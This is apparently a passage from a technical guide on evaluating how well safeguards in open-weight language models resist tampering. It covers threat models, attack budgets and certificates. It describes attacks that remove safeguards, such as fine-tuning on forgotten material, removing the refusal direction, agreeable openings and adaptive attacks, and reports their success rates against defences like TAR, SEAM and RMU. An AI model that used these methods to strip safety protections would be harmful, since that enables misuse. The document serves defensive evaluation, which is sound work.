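Qi and colleagues compare a well-stated claim to the rating of a burglar-resistant safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert attacker who uses a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating specifies the attacker's skill, tools and time, and it doesn't cover attacks that use other tools or last longer.

A comparable claim for an unlearned model, with illustrative numbers, might read: "An expert who fine-tunes the published weights, fully or with low-rank adaptation, on up to 1,000 biology texts for up to 500 steps cannot raise the WMDP biology score above 35% while keeping at least 90% of the MMLU score." Another laboratory could test this claim and might find it false.

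Fifteen minutes of resistance is valuable against a burglar, who might be caught in that time, but nobody interrupts an attacker who is working on a downloaded model. Once one person has removed the safeguard, they can also share the altered model with everyone else. A delay may therefore be worth very little. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) made a similar point about image classifiers, arguing that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. A stated budget makes a claim testable, but the claim is reassuring only if real attackers are unlikely to exceed that budget, which is the subject of "Setting the attacker's budget".

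### The quantity to estimate

With the threat model settled, the tester can write down what the test is trying to measure:

$$H^{*} = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} H(a(M)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{cost}(a) \le B \quad \text{and} \quad U(a(M)) \ge (1-\delta)\,U(M)$$

Here $M$ is the protected model as published. An attack $a$ is a complete procedure, including its data and settings, and $a(M)$ is the model it produces. $\mathcal{A}$ is the class of attacks that the threat model permits, and $B$ is the attack budget. $H$ measures harm, for instance by accuracy on WMDP or by the StrongREJECT score. $U$ measures general ability, and $\delta$ is the share of that ability that the attacked model may lose. $H^{*}$ is the most harm that any permitted attack can elicit within the budget while keeping the loss of general ability within $\delta$.

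The condition on $U$ is the utility constraint. Hossain and colleagues measure $H$ with StrongREJECT and $U$ with MMLU-Pro, and set $\delta$ to 0.1. When they removed the constraint, some attacked models scored as very harmful but had lost so much ability that they might be little practical help to a criminal. A grader can give a high score to a willing, specific and convincing answer even when its content is wrong.

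The constraint can also lead evaluators to miss real danger, because an attacker who wants help with one narrow task may not care if the model forgets history or law. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks may not need to preserve general ability, but they treat the constraint as a practical protection against overfitting to the harm score. The most harmful model that the constraint excluded is therefore worth reporting, along with its remaining general ability.

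Hossain and colleagues measure the loss relative to the model as it was just before the attack. If the safeguard had already damaged that model, $U(M)$ is low, and the attacked model can meet the condition even if it is badly impaired. Reporting the original model's score as well makes this damage visible.

As with prompts, trying some of the attacks gives only a lower bound on $H^{*}$, so the choice of attacks largely determines how good the estimate is.

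### Attack families and the weaknesses they test

Fine-tuning attacks differ most in their training data. Training on harmful answers, or on the forget set, tests whether direct examples quickly bring the behaviour back. For unlearned knowledge, this test is ambiguous because the examples may teach the model something new. Training on related material, such as other biology papers, tests whether the model recovers knowledge that the examples do not contain. Training on harmless text, such as encyclopaedia articles, tests whether the safeguard depends on the weights staying almost unchanged.

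A suite also needs both full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, and low-rank fine-tuning, which trains only a low-rank addition to them. Full fine-tuning can in principle reach any weights that the low-rank method can, but the two follow different paths in training, and a defence may block only one of them. TAR's developers ran two attacks that differed only in this choice. Full fine-tuning recovered part of the hazardous knowledge (about 45% accuracy), while the low-rank version largely broke the defence.

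Attacks on activations test whether the safeguard acts at one point in the computation and leaves the knowledge intact in the layers above, as RMU did. Pruning tests whether the safeguard sits in a small set of weights that an attacker can delete without much damage to the rest of the model.

Gradient-optimised inputs, from the prompt searches described earlier, test whether the unaltered published model will still produce the unwanted answer. A failed search is weak evidence that it won't if the defence adds noise, as RMU does.

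Che and colleagues measured how much these families overlap. They looked for principal components in the success of their 11 attacks on 65 unlearned models. These components are weighted combinations of the attacks that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. Three components accounted for 89% of the variation. The strongest seemed to separate full and low-rank fine-tuning on biology papers from all the other attacks. Attacks that worked in similar ways tended to cluster together, except that fine-tuning on encyclopaedia text clustered with the prompt attacks that use no gradients.

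A tester with limited time should therefore try one attack from each cluster before trying variants of the same attack. Carlini and colleagues likewise warned in 2019 that running many nearly identical attacks adds little. But the 89% describes only the 11 attacks in the study. An attack that Che and colleagues left out could expose a weakness that none of the three components reflects.

### Attacks that need no training

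Developers of tamper-resistant models have concentrated on defending against fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested two methods that need less compute, involve no gradient training, and were not among the 11 that Che and colleagues used. One finds a direction in the activations associated with refusing and removes it from the weights. The other makes the model continue a response that already begins by agreeing to the request. Researchers knew of both methods but had not tested them systematically against these defences.

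Kuo and colleagues applied them to models protected with TAR and with SEAM, a defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Let $g_h$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and $g_b$ the gradient of the loss on harmless ones. When an attacker takes a training step of size $\eta$ to lower the harmful loss, the harmless loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_b \approx -\eta\, g_h \cdot g_b$$

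SEAM trains the model so that the two gradients point in opposing directions. The product $g_h \cdot g_b$ is then negative, so every training step towards harmful answers makes harmless ones worse. Removing a direction from the weights takes no training steps, so it does not trigger this effect.

The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered, as judged by another language model, on three sets of requests.

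| Requests | Safeguard | No attack (%) | Agreeable opening (%) | Direction removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Ordinary refusal training | 13 | 20 | 85 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 |
| AdvBench | Ordinary refusal training | 5 | 10 | 97 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 |
| HarmBench | Ordinary refusal training | 7 | 11 | 97 |
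| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 |

Before any attack, SEAM looks safest on all three sets. After direction removal, it is almost as vulnerable as a model with ordinary refusal training, while TAR resists the attack better. The agreeable opening does little by itself at this size, but on smaller models it can make direction removal much more effective. On the 3-billion-parameter SEAM model, direction removal alone reached 41% on BeaverTails, and adding the agreeable opening raised that to 80%.

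Kuo and colleagues summarize their results as a rise from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, but TAR on HarmBench answered 29% of requests before any attack. They also report two figures for TAR on HarmBench after direction removal, 33% and 77%, for what they describe as the same full search. The SEAM figures are firmer evidence because they are consistent throughout the paper.

The way they counted successes also matters. They tried 96 variants of the edit and counted a request as answered if any variant produced a harmful answer. Write $h(a,x)$ for the result of variant $a$ on request $x$. Choosing the best variant for each request can only give a higher average than choosing one variant for all of them:

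$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\, \max_{a}\, h(a,x) \;\ge\; \max_{a}\, \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\, h(a,x)$$

The left-hand side is a reasonable measure for refusals, because an attacker can keep many altered copies of the model, send each request to all of them and see which one complies. The same measure would be a bad test of knowledge on multiple-choice questions. If ten models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on about 94% of questions, but the attacker wouldn't know which model was right.

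When Kuo and colleagues used separate prompts to choose a single variant in advance, that variant raised SEAM's rate to 58% on BeaverTails and 84% on AdvBench, but only to 8% on HarmBench. With five variants, the rates were 69%, 95% and 90% respectively, so the attack remains strong without the full search. These rates measure how often refusal failed, but not how useful the answers were, because the success criterion did not include general ability.

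These results also cast doubt on tests in which fine-tuning fails, because fine-tuning could in principle reach the same weights as direction removal. Carlini and colleagues similarly noted that, for image classifiers, when an attack without gradients beats one that uses them, the gradient-based attack is probably not working properly. If a simple edit succeeds on a model that seemed to resist fine-tuning, the tester should strengthen the fine-tuning attack.

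*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 workshop paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, also found that attacks can substantially increase harmful responses without changing any weights. It tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had built safety into its initial training, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard, and Qwen3.5-9B. The attacks either combined a malicious system prompt with a scripted opening or cancelled the refusal direction in the activations. The paper recommends testing at the level of prompts, internal representations and weights before release.

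Both studies concern refusals, so they don't show that these attacks would restore unlearned knowledge. But a suite that tests a refusal safeguard only with fine-tuning omits some of the least resource-intensive attacks available to someone who holds the weights.

Training a defence against attacks that its training had left out helps only partly. Kuo and colleagues added direction removal to the training and lowered the success rates of their attacks by 10% to 20%. Testers still need to try other attacks on the resulting model, because Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence can overfit to the attack used in its training.

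### Adaptive attacks

Even a varied suite consists of attacks that researchers developed against earlier defences. Carlini and colleagues point out that such attacks, with their usual settings, may work poorly or fail against a new defence. They therefore regard adaptive attacks as the most important part of an evaluation. In an adaptive attack, the tester studies how the defence works and builds an attack to defeat it. The adapted prompt search that Łucki and colleagues used against RMU is an example.

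An adaptive attack can still be a poor test of a defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences for image classifiers that leading conferences had recently published. Almost all the developers had tested their defences with adaptive attacks, a practice that hardly existed in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still got around all thirteen using only well-known techniques. Some developers had reused an attack that broke an older defence without adapting it to the new one. Others had optimised a loss that was a poor measure of whether the attack succeeded, so even optimising it perfectly could have failed to break the defence.

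The attacks that worked were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. Tramèr and colleagues advise starting with the simplest attack and adding complexity only when it fails, because it is easier to see what went wrong in a simple attack. No single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences, so they concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. The same reasoning probably applies to language models. An automated suite such as the one from Hossain and colleagues can set a minimum standard, but someone still has to study each new defence.

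### Checking that the attack works

When an attack fails, either the safeguard is strong or the attack is faulty. Carlini and colleagues list several checks that help tell which, and three of them apply directly to tampering.

An attack should succeed on an undefended model. For refusals, Kuo and colleagues found that direction removal worked on 85% to 97% of requests when the model had only ordinary refusal training. This comparison is harder for unlearning, because the original model already knows the answers and the attack has little to restore. A better control is an unlearned model that other researchers have already broken, such as one treated with RMU. Carlini and colleagues similarly suggest trying a new attack on defences known to be weak, or on models the tester has deliberately weakened.

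A larger budget should not make the attack weaker. If $H^{*}(B)$ is the most harm possible within budget $B$, then

$$B_1 \le B_2 \;\Rightarrow\; H^{*}(B_1) \le H^{*}(B_2)$$

because everything the smaller budget allows is also possible with the larger one. An actual fine-tuning run can still get worse as it goes on, for instance by damaging the model. An attacker would keep the best version from along the way, and the tester should do the same. If the best result still falls when the budget grows, something is wrong with the search. Carlini and colleagues also recommend doubling the number of steps. If this improves the result, the original run was too short.

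An adaptive attack should do at least as well as the standard one, because an attacker who understands the defence can still run the standard attack. If a supposedly adaptive attack does worse, it was probably adapted badly.

### An adaptive attack that failed the checks

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, June 2026) shows why these checks matter. Its unlearning method starts from the observation that existing methods and fine-tuning attackers alter many of the same directions in the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 50 strongest directions accounted for 34% of a simulated attacker's weight change and 33% to 41% of the change made by existing unlearning methods. RepSelect suppresses the strongest directions before each unlearning update, which reduces their share of its weight change to about 6%.

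They then ran several attacks on their own method, two of which matter here. The first was ordinary fine-tuning, which trained the unlearned model for ten passes on held-back harmful material. The second was an adaptive attack, which estimated the directions that RepSelect suppresses and suppressed them in its own updates too, so that its changes fell where RepSelect's had. The table shows the average probability that the models gave to correct answers in biology and to harmful responses about animal abuse. The last column shows the result of the adaptive attack on the original model, before unlearning.

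| Model and subject | RepSelect, no attack | RepSelect, ordinary fine-tuning | RepSelect, adaptive attack | Original model, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, biology | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.023 | 0.164 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, animal abuse | 0.128 | 0.178 | 0.138 | 0.165 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, biology | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.025 | 0.068 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, animal abuse | 0.090 | 0.183 | 0.102 | 0.142 |

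In all four settings, the adaptive attack recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning, which uses no knowledge of the defence. Sondej and colleagues conclude that knowing how the defence works gives an attacker no advantage, since a rational attacker would choose ordinary fine-tuning. That is the right choice between these two attacks, but an adaptive attack that does worse than an uninformed one does not show that an informed attacker has nothing better available.

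The attack was also weak on undefended models. It raised the original Llama model's probability of harmful responses about animal abuse only from 0.156 to 0.165, while ordinary fine-tuning raised the *protected* Llama model's probability to 0.178. The low numbers in the adaptive column therefore reflect a weak attack at least as much as a strong defence. Sondej and colleagues invite other researchers to design more varied adaptive attacks.

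The evidence for RepSelect therefore comes mainly from tests with ordinary fine-tuning, and is much stronger for knowledge than for behaviour. On biology, the original Llama model gave correct answers a probability of 0.160. Unlearning reduced this to 0.017, and fine-tuning raised it only to 0.033, recovering about 11% of the loss. On animal abuse, fine-tuning raised the unlearned Llama model's value above the original model's 0.156.

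Even the biology result may somewhat overstate how well the unlearning holds up, because Sondej and colleagues chose the settings of every method, including RepSelect, to minimise what this same fine-tuning attack could recover. That keeps the comparison between methods fair, but a different attack might recover more.

A tester can avoid this kind of weak adaptive attack by giving the adaptation an adjustable strength, where zero means ordinary fine-tuning, and including that strength in the search. The best result should then be at least as high as ordinary fine-tuning's, and if it is lower, the search has failed.

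## Setting the attacker's budget

A claim about tamper resistance holds only up to the attack budget $B$ from the previous section, which covers data, training, search and skill. Developers often state only the number of training steps, but published tests show that changing the other limits can reverse a result.

### What makes up a budget

An attacker may need very little data. Yin, Liu and colleagues (*Crossing the Margin Cliff*, 2026) applied 14 unlearning methods to a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and fine-tuned each resulting model on 20 questions and answers from TOFU's forget set. When they then asked other questions from the forget set, the answers' overlap with the correct text averaged 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they regard as substantial recovery. Larger models don't seem to need more data. When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on 64 harmful examples, the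 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached a StrongREJECT score of 0.93, against 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

How closely an attacker's fine-tuning data resembles the forgotten material can matter more than how much data there is. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) attacked unlearned versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with one pass of fine-tuning over TOFU's retain set, its forget set, or both. They measured *extraction strength*. If an answer has $|y|$ word-pieces and the tester has to supply the first $k$ before the model completes the rest correctly, the extraction strength is $1 - k/|y|$. A score near 1 means the model can recite almost the whole answer from the question alone.

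| Attacker's data | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Retain set | 0.058 | 0.085 |
| Forget set | 0.075 | 0.204 |
| Both | 0.810 | 0.396 |

Adding the 400-question forget set to the 3,600-question retain set lengthened the training by only a ninth but raised the RMU model's score from 0.058 to 0.810. The same training raised the score of a model that had never seen the forgotten biographies only from 0.063 to 0.075, so the attack mostly recovered old knowledge. Training on the forget set alone recovered much less, perhaps because one pass over 400 questions is a tenth as much training as one pass over 4,000.

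Chen and colleagues give a reason why the content of the data matters. In a layer that multiplies its inputs $x_j$ by weights $W_{ij}$ to produce outputs $z_i$, the gradient of the loss $L$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\, x_j$$

If input $x_j$ is zero on all of the attacker's texts, training on them leaves every weight attached to that input unchanged. An unlearning method that edits only those weights will survive fine-tuning on such texts, but texts closer to the forgotten subject activate the input, so fine-tuning on them can change the edited weights.

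A common estimate of the compute needed to train a model is $6PD$ arithmetic operations, where $P$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The shortest attack by Chen and colleagues took about 30 minutes on a 1-billion-parameter model and over an hour on a 14-billion-parameter one. An attacker also has to find settings that work, so the total compute is the compute for one run multiplied by the number of runs. Hossain and colleagues allow 40 trials for each pair of model and attack in their main tests, which would take 20 hours at 30 minutes per trial.

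Skill is harder to measure. An experienced attacker may find good settings in two or three trials, while a novice can use an automated search instead. Inventing a new attack takes more skill than either, but once one person has published it, others can run it without understanding the defence. A test report can at least state how many days the testers spent, what experience they had and whether they knew how the defence worked.

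### Why a number of steps says little

Suppose a developer reports that a model "resists 5,000 steps" of fine-tuning. At each step, the training program computes an update from a batch of examples and multiplies it by the *learning rate*, $\eta$. If no update is longer than $u$ before this multiplication, the weights move by at most

$$\lVert \theta_N - \theta_0 \rVert \le N \eta u$$

after $N$ steps. With a hundredth of the learning rate, 5,000 steps are guaranteed to stay as close to the starting weights as 50 steps at the full rate. The batch size matters too, because 5,000 steps cover 20,000 examples in batches of 4 and 320,000 in batches of 64. The claim also leaves out what the examples were about.

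Chen and colleagues varied only the learning rate and kept the number of steps fixed. The table shows extraction strength for the 1-billion-parameter model after one pass over both TOFU sets. "Pruning" is their own method, which deletes 3% of the weights in the model's feed-forward layers, choosing those that matter more to the forget set than to the retain set.

| Learning rate | RMU | NPO | Pruning |
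|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| Half the standard rate | 0.047 | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| Standard rate | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| Double | 0.611 | 0.259 | 0.178 |
| Five times | 0.358 | 0.270 | 0.207 |
| Ten times | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.129 |

RMU looks like the best of the three methods at half the standard rate but is by far the worst at the standard rate. At ten times the standard rate the three are nearly equal, but only because the attack damaged every model. RMU's general ability, also on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.581 to 0.445. The most effective rate is double the standard for RMU and five times the standard for the other two, so a tester who uses one rate for every model will understate how vulnerable some of them are.

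The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, had just as large an effect. Three attacks with different optimisers each made one pass over the same data at ten times the standard learning rate. Plain stochastic gradient descent recovered nothing from any method. One adaptive optimiser cut the RMU model's general ability from 0.581 to 0.274 and did similar damage to the others. Another adaptive optimiser raised RMU's extraction strength to 0.597 and left its general ability intact.

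Plain gradient descent probably failed mainly because its learning rates were too low, not because the safeguards resisted it. It changes each weight by $\eta g$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the gradient. Adaptive optimisers divide by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so the change is closer to $\eta$. If gradients are around 0.001, plain gradient descent moves the weights about a thousand times less at the same learning rate. A fair test would have included much higher rates.

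Chen and colleagues therefore kept only the eight settings in which at least one method's extraction strength rose by 0.10 or more. This rule works because their comparison includes RMU, the already-broken control described in the previous section. Without such a control, the rule could discard a strong attack because the defences were all excellent and each kept the rise below 0.10.

Unstated settings may also explain part of the gap between the results of developers and outside testers. According to a 2025 review cited by Hossain and colleagues, developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while other researchers have found in tests that state-of-the-art methods resist only several hundred.

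### How the budget can decide the verdict

In an experiment with two defences, Booster and a version of TAR, Hossain and colleagues show how much the results depend on the attacker's budget. Booster trains a model so that a simulated step of training on harmful data improves its harmful answers as little as possible. Developers had designed several defences for weaker attackers than those in the main benchmark, so the researchers added a weak attack, limited to 64 training steps on data that was 2% harmful.

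The researchers tried 40 settings of the weak attack on the undefended model and chose the one that worked best. They then tuned each defence to withstand that attack. Finally, they searched again for the best weak and strong attacks on the tuned models, so that the attacker could respond to the defence.

Under the weak attack, tuned Booster cut the StrongREJECT score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, which is close to complete protection. The reductions were smaller on Llama-3-8B, where Booster cut the score from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version and TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on the chat version. Under the strong attack, which didn't have the weak attack's limits, the score was at least 0.82 for both defences on all three models, with default or tuned settings.

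A tester could thus publish either verdict on Booster from sound measurements. The weak budget suits a customer of a fine-tuning service who hides a few harmful examples among ordinary ones to get past the provider's checks. With batches of 16, for instance, 64 steps would cover 1,024 examples, of which about 20 would be harmful. Someone who has downloaded the weights has no need to hide harmful examples and no reason to stop at 64 steps, so the result under the strong budget is the relevant one for an open-weight model.

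### Repeated tries

A budget that allows many runs is much more dangerous than the success rate of a single run suggests. If each run succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ runs succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each run succeeds with probability $p = 0.2$, the attacker has a 67% chance of at least one success in five runs and a 99.99% chance in 40. Averaging over runs would hide this, as averaging over attacks does. The attacker can usually find a successful run by asking each altered model a few questions with known answers.

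The same formula shows that a few failed runs prove little. If five runs all fail, the true success rate per run could still be as high as 45%, because a rate of 45% would produce five failures in a row about 5% of the time. After 40 straight failures, the rate could still be as high as 7%. At that rate, an attacker who makes another 40 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

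Runs can differ in their settings or only in their random seed, which determines things like the order of the examples. ("Checking a published claim of durability" covers the effect of seeds on published defences.) An automated search uses earlier results to choose later settings, so its runs are not independent, and it should usually do better than the formula predicts.

Reporting the best of many runs also inflates the score by chance. The WMDP biology test has 1,273 questions, so a model that guesses at random will average 25%, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points. The best of 40 such models would score about 27.6% on average. Testers can remove this bias by choosing the best run on one set of questions and scoring it on another.

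### Measuring harm across a range of budgets

Testing at a single budget shows only whether the safeguard passes or fails there, so it is more informative to plot the most harm reached at each budget. The curve shows how quickly the safeguard fails as the budget grows, and readers can find the result for the attacker they have in mind. Chen and colleagues provide the data for such a curve by training for up to ten passes at the standard learning rate. The last column is for a model trained without the forget set.

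| Passes | RMU | NPO | Pruning | Without the forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 | 0.068 |
| 2 | 0.649 | 0.200 | 0.161 | 0.084 |
| 3 | 0.792 | 0.255 | 0.203 | 0.097 |
| 5 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 | 0.126 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 | 0.365 |

If a developer required extraction strength to stay below 0.15, NPO and pruning would both meet that requirement after one pass but fail it after two. After ten passes, most of the answers have returned under all three methods.

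The curve also shows that pruning delays the attacker by roughly one pass compared with NPO. The NPO model reaches 0.255 after three passes, and the pruned model reaches the same score after about four. In exchange for that delay, the developer accepts a general ability of 0.405 before any attack, compared with 0.568 for NPO. The one-pass result alone could not show whether pruning had stopped the attack or only delayed it.

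Yin and colleagues varied the amount of data instead, from 1 to 100 forget-set examples. For the 14 existing methods, more examples brought recovery closer to the model's score before unlearning. A full evaluation would test every combination of data, training and search, but five values for each would already mean 125 combinations per model. A practical compromise is to raise all three together in a few steps, for example from a hobbyist's budget to a well-funded laboratory's, and to search the remaining settings at each level.

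A single small attack budget can still be useful for comparing many models. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) attacked versions of Llama-3.1-8B treated with 11 unlearning methods. They fine-tuned each version on 50 documents from the forget set for five passes, in batches of four, with one learning rate. They set a limit of 500 steps, but if each document counts as one example, the attack takes only about 63, so here too, reporting only the step limit would mislead readers. They say that a stronger attack would recover more from every model, and they claim only to rank the methods, not to show that any is robust.

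The amount of WMDP accuracy that returned fell into three ranges:

| Effect of unlearning | Methods | Accuracy recovered (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no change to the model | 3 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Changes mainly around the hazardous subject | 5 | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Damage to the whole model | 3 | 0.0 to 1.2 |

Six of the 11 models recovered almost nothing, but none of them was robust. Three had never lost the knowledge, so the attack had nothing to restore. The other three had collapsed, with accuracy on ordinary subjects falling steeply as well. RMU, which recovered 27.4 points, had at least suppressed the knowledge without ruining the model. Ranking models by recovered accuracy is therefore meaningful only among those that forgot the subject and still work.

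A ranking of defenses at one attack budget may not hold at others. In the learning-rate tests by Chen and colleagues, RMU went from best to worst when the rate doubled. On their 3-billion-parameter model, RMU also resisted better than NPO when the attacker had only one of the two datasets, but much worse when the attacker had both. Before relying on a ranking from one small budget, a tester should check whether it holds at a much larger one.

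Both papers also describe ways to predict recovery without running an attack, by comparing the weights or their gradients before and after unlearning. Chen and colleagues' score takes 25 seconds to compute on a 1-billion-parameter model. Across 30 unlearned models, it had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the amount recovered, compared with −0.36 for the plain distance the weights moved. In Ataee and Triantafillou's study, the size of the change on the forget set had a rank correlation of 0.65 with recovery across 11 models. These scores could help testers decide which models to attack first, but they are not evidence of robustness, because each was tested on a small number of related models with a fixed attack.

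### Anchoring the budget

Evaluators who have a curve must still choose which budget matters for their decision. One approach is to name an attacker and estimate their resources. This ties the test to a threat and shows how large a realistic budget is. Even a student with one graphics card for a week could run the shortest attack by Chen and colleagues on a 1-billion-parameter model more than 300 times. If each run had a 1% chance of success, the student would still have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. However, the estimate goes out of date, because published weights stay available while hardware gets cheaper.

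A budget can also be a fraction of what the developer spent on training the model, so that it grows with the training cost. An attacker who could afford the full cost could train their own model and would not need to break a safeguard. But even a small percentage can be a large budget. If a model was trained on 15 trillion word-pieces, an attack that uses 1,000 texts of 500 word-pieces each for ten passes processes 5 million word-pieces, or one three-millionth of the original training. A budget of 1% would allow 30,000 such attacks. A developer who tests with "less than 0.001% of the training cost" may already be testing a strong attacker.

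A more informative comparison is with the amount of training needed to teach the material to a model that never had it. The safeguard gives no protection against an attacker who can do that much training, since they could simply teach the model the facts. In the table of passes above, the model trained without the forget set reached 0.365 after ten passes. RMU passed that score within one pass. By interpolation, NPO reached it after about 4.5 passes and pruning after about 5.5. Relearning therefore took less than 10% as many passes as learning from nothing for RMU, about 45% for NPO and about 55% for pruning. This comparison needs a suitable never-trained model, which the next section discusses. It also assumes that the attacker has the material to teach. If hazardous knowledge is hard to find, an attacker may be unable to teach it from nothing with any amount of training.

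The tester can also keep raising the budget until the safeguard fails. This requires no guess about the attacker and produces the whole curve. A result such as "fails at 2,000 texts and 50 trials" is harder to misread than a pass at a budget the developer chose. But the test can be expensive, and if the tester's money runs out before the safeguard fails, the breaking point remains unknown. Judging whether a breaking point is high enough also requires one of the other anchors. ("Reporting a result and using it in a release decision" covers a high-budget test by OpenAI.)

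For a release decision, it is probably best to measure the curve as far as the tester's resources allow and mark on it both the budget needed to learn from scratch and the budget of the strongest attacker the developer worries about. A safeguard that fails well below both marks doesn't justify publishing the weights, however many steps it survived.

### A certificate for a whole class of attacks

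All these tests try particular attacks, so they can miss a better one. Yin and colleagues offer a mathematical guarantee that covers every attack within a stated budget. The guarantee is about the *margin*, the log-probability of the correct word-piece in an answer minus that of the strongest wrong one. A negative margin means the model gives a wrong word-piece a higher probability than the correct one. They take the margin at the point in each answer where the model is least certain, and average it over the forget set.

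Yin and colleagues compare the unlearned model with a reference model trained only on the retain set. Let $\Delta_0$ be the unlearned model's average margin minus the reference model's. Existing methods nearly always stop while $\Delta_0$ is positive, so the unlearned model favours the forgotten answers more than a model that never saw them does. Yin and colleagues add a short round of training, called margin calibration, that lowers the margin until $\Delta_0$ is negative.

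Now suppose that an attacker takes $N$ steps, each of which moves the weights by a distance of at most $s$. Afterwards, the difference satisfies

$$\Delta_N \le \Delta_0 + N\left(Gs + \tfrac{1}{2}Ls^2\right) + c$$

Here $G$ is the steepest slope of the margin anywhere in the region of weights that the attack may explore, $L$ limits how fast that slope can change, and $c$ is a correction that can be kept below 0.1. If the right-hand side is negative, no attack in the class can restore the average margin to the reference level. This holds for full fine-tuning, low-rank fine-tuning and adaptive attacks.

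The bound grows in proportion to the number of steps, and faster than in proportion to their size. Suppose one step can raise the margin by at most 0.1. After margin calibration, the 1-billion-parameter model first treated with NPO had a $\Delta_0$ of −4.0, so the certificate would cover 39 steps. For a model first treated with SimNPO, a variant of NPO, $\Delta_0$ was −43, so the certificate would cover about 430 steps. For one method, margin calibration failed to make $\Delta_0$ negative, so no certificate was possible. A longer attack may also move further from the starting weights, and widening the region to include it can only increase $G$ and $L$.

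In the attacks Yin and colleagues measured, the bound overstated the attacker's progress by a factor of ten to a hundred or more. A model may therefore withstand many more steps than the certificate guarantees, so they rely mainly on attack experiments for evidence of robustness. After fine-tuning on 20 examples, calibrated models scored 0.18 on average, down from 0.41, and no calibrated model exceeded 0.33 with up to 100 examples. Their adaptive attack, which directly raised the margin, reached only 0.154, compared with 0.179 for ordinary fine-tuning, so by the check described in the previous section it was probably a weak adaptation.

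The certificate against "every attack" in effect covers only attacks that keep the weights within a distance of $Ns$ of the published ones. Fine-tuning tends to keep the weights close to where they started, but deleting weights (pruning) does not. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, unlearning with RMU or NPO moved the 1-billion-parameter model's weights by a distance of about 1, while deleting 3% of the feed-forward weights moved them by about 111. Pruning on that scale would probably fall far outside a radius chosen for fine-tuning. The guarantee also applies only to an average, so a few dangerous answers could return while the average stayed below the reference.

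Margin calibration also lowered the average utility score on TOFU from 0.27 to 0.11 for the 1-billion-parameter models. It reduced general knowledge less at larger sizes, where MMLU scores stayed within three points of the uncalibrated model's for 11 of the 14 methods.

### Defences that slow training down

Some defences try to make harmful fine-tuning converge slowly, so that the attacker runs out of budget first. A simple loss shows how this can work. Along a direction in which the loss has curvature $\lambda$, gradient descent reduces the remaining distance to the minimum by a factor of $(1 - \eta\lambda)$ at each step, so after $N$ steps the fraction left is

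$$(1 - \eta\lambda)^N$$

Training becomes unstable if the learning rate $\eta$ exceeds $2/\lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature in any direction. If the developer makes this curvature 100 times larger, the attacker has to use a learning rate about 100 times smaller and needs about 100 times as many steps to make the same progress in all the other directions.

An attacker who holds the weights can change the training method. In this example, rescaling the steep direction removes the obstacle, and adaptive optimisers do some of that rescaling automatically. A defence can therefore look strong against one optimiser and weak against another, even with the same number of steps. Real models are far more complicated than this loss, so the example doesn't prove that every such defence will fail. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports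 fundamental limits on this approach, which may narrow the workable methods for open-weight models. It points to cryptographic methods and architectural changes as more promising directions.

Even a slowdown that no attacker can bypass has to be large in absolute terms. A factor of 100 would stretch a 30-minute attack to 50 hours on the same hardware, which might discourage a casual user but not someone with a serious purpose. Developers should therefore report the hours and money an attacker needs to reach a stated level of harm, with and without the defence, after searching over optimisers and learning rates in both cases.

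## Telling recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge

A relearning attack trains the unlearned model on text about the forgotten subject, and that text can teach the model facts it never had. Suppose the model's score on hazardous questions rises from 27% to 50% after the attack. The unlearning failed if the facts behind the increase were still in the weights, but it may have worked if the attacker's texts supplied them, in which case the tester has shown only that the model can still learn.

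In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that some evaluations add so much new information that they re-teach the model during the test. They recommend that evaluators minimize the information an attack adds.

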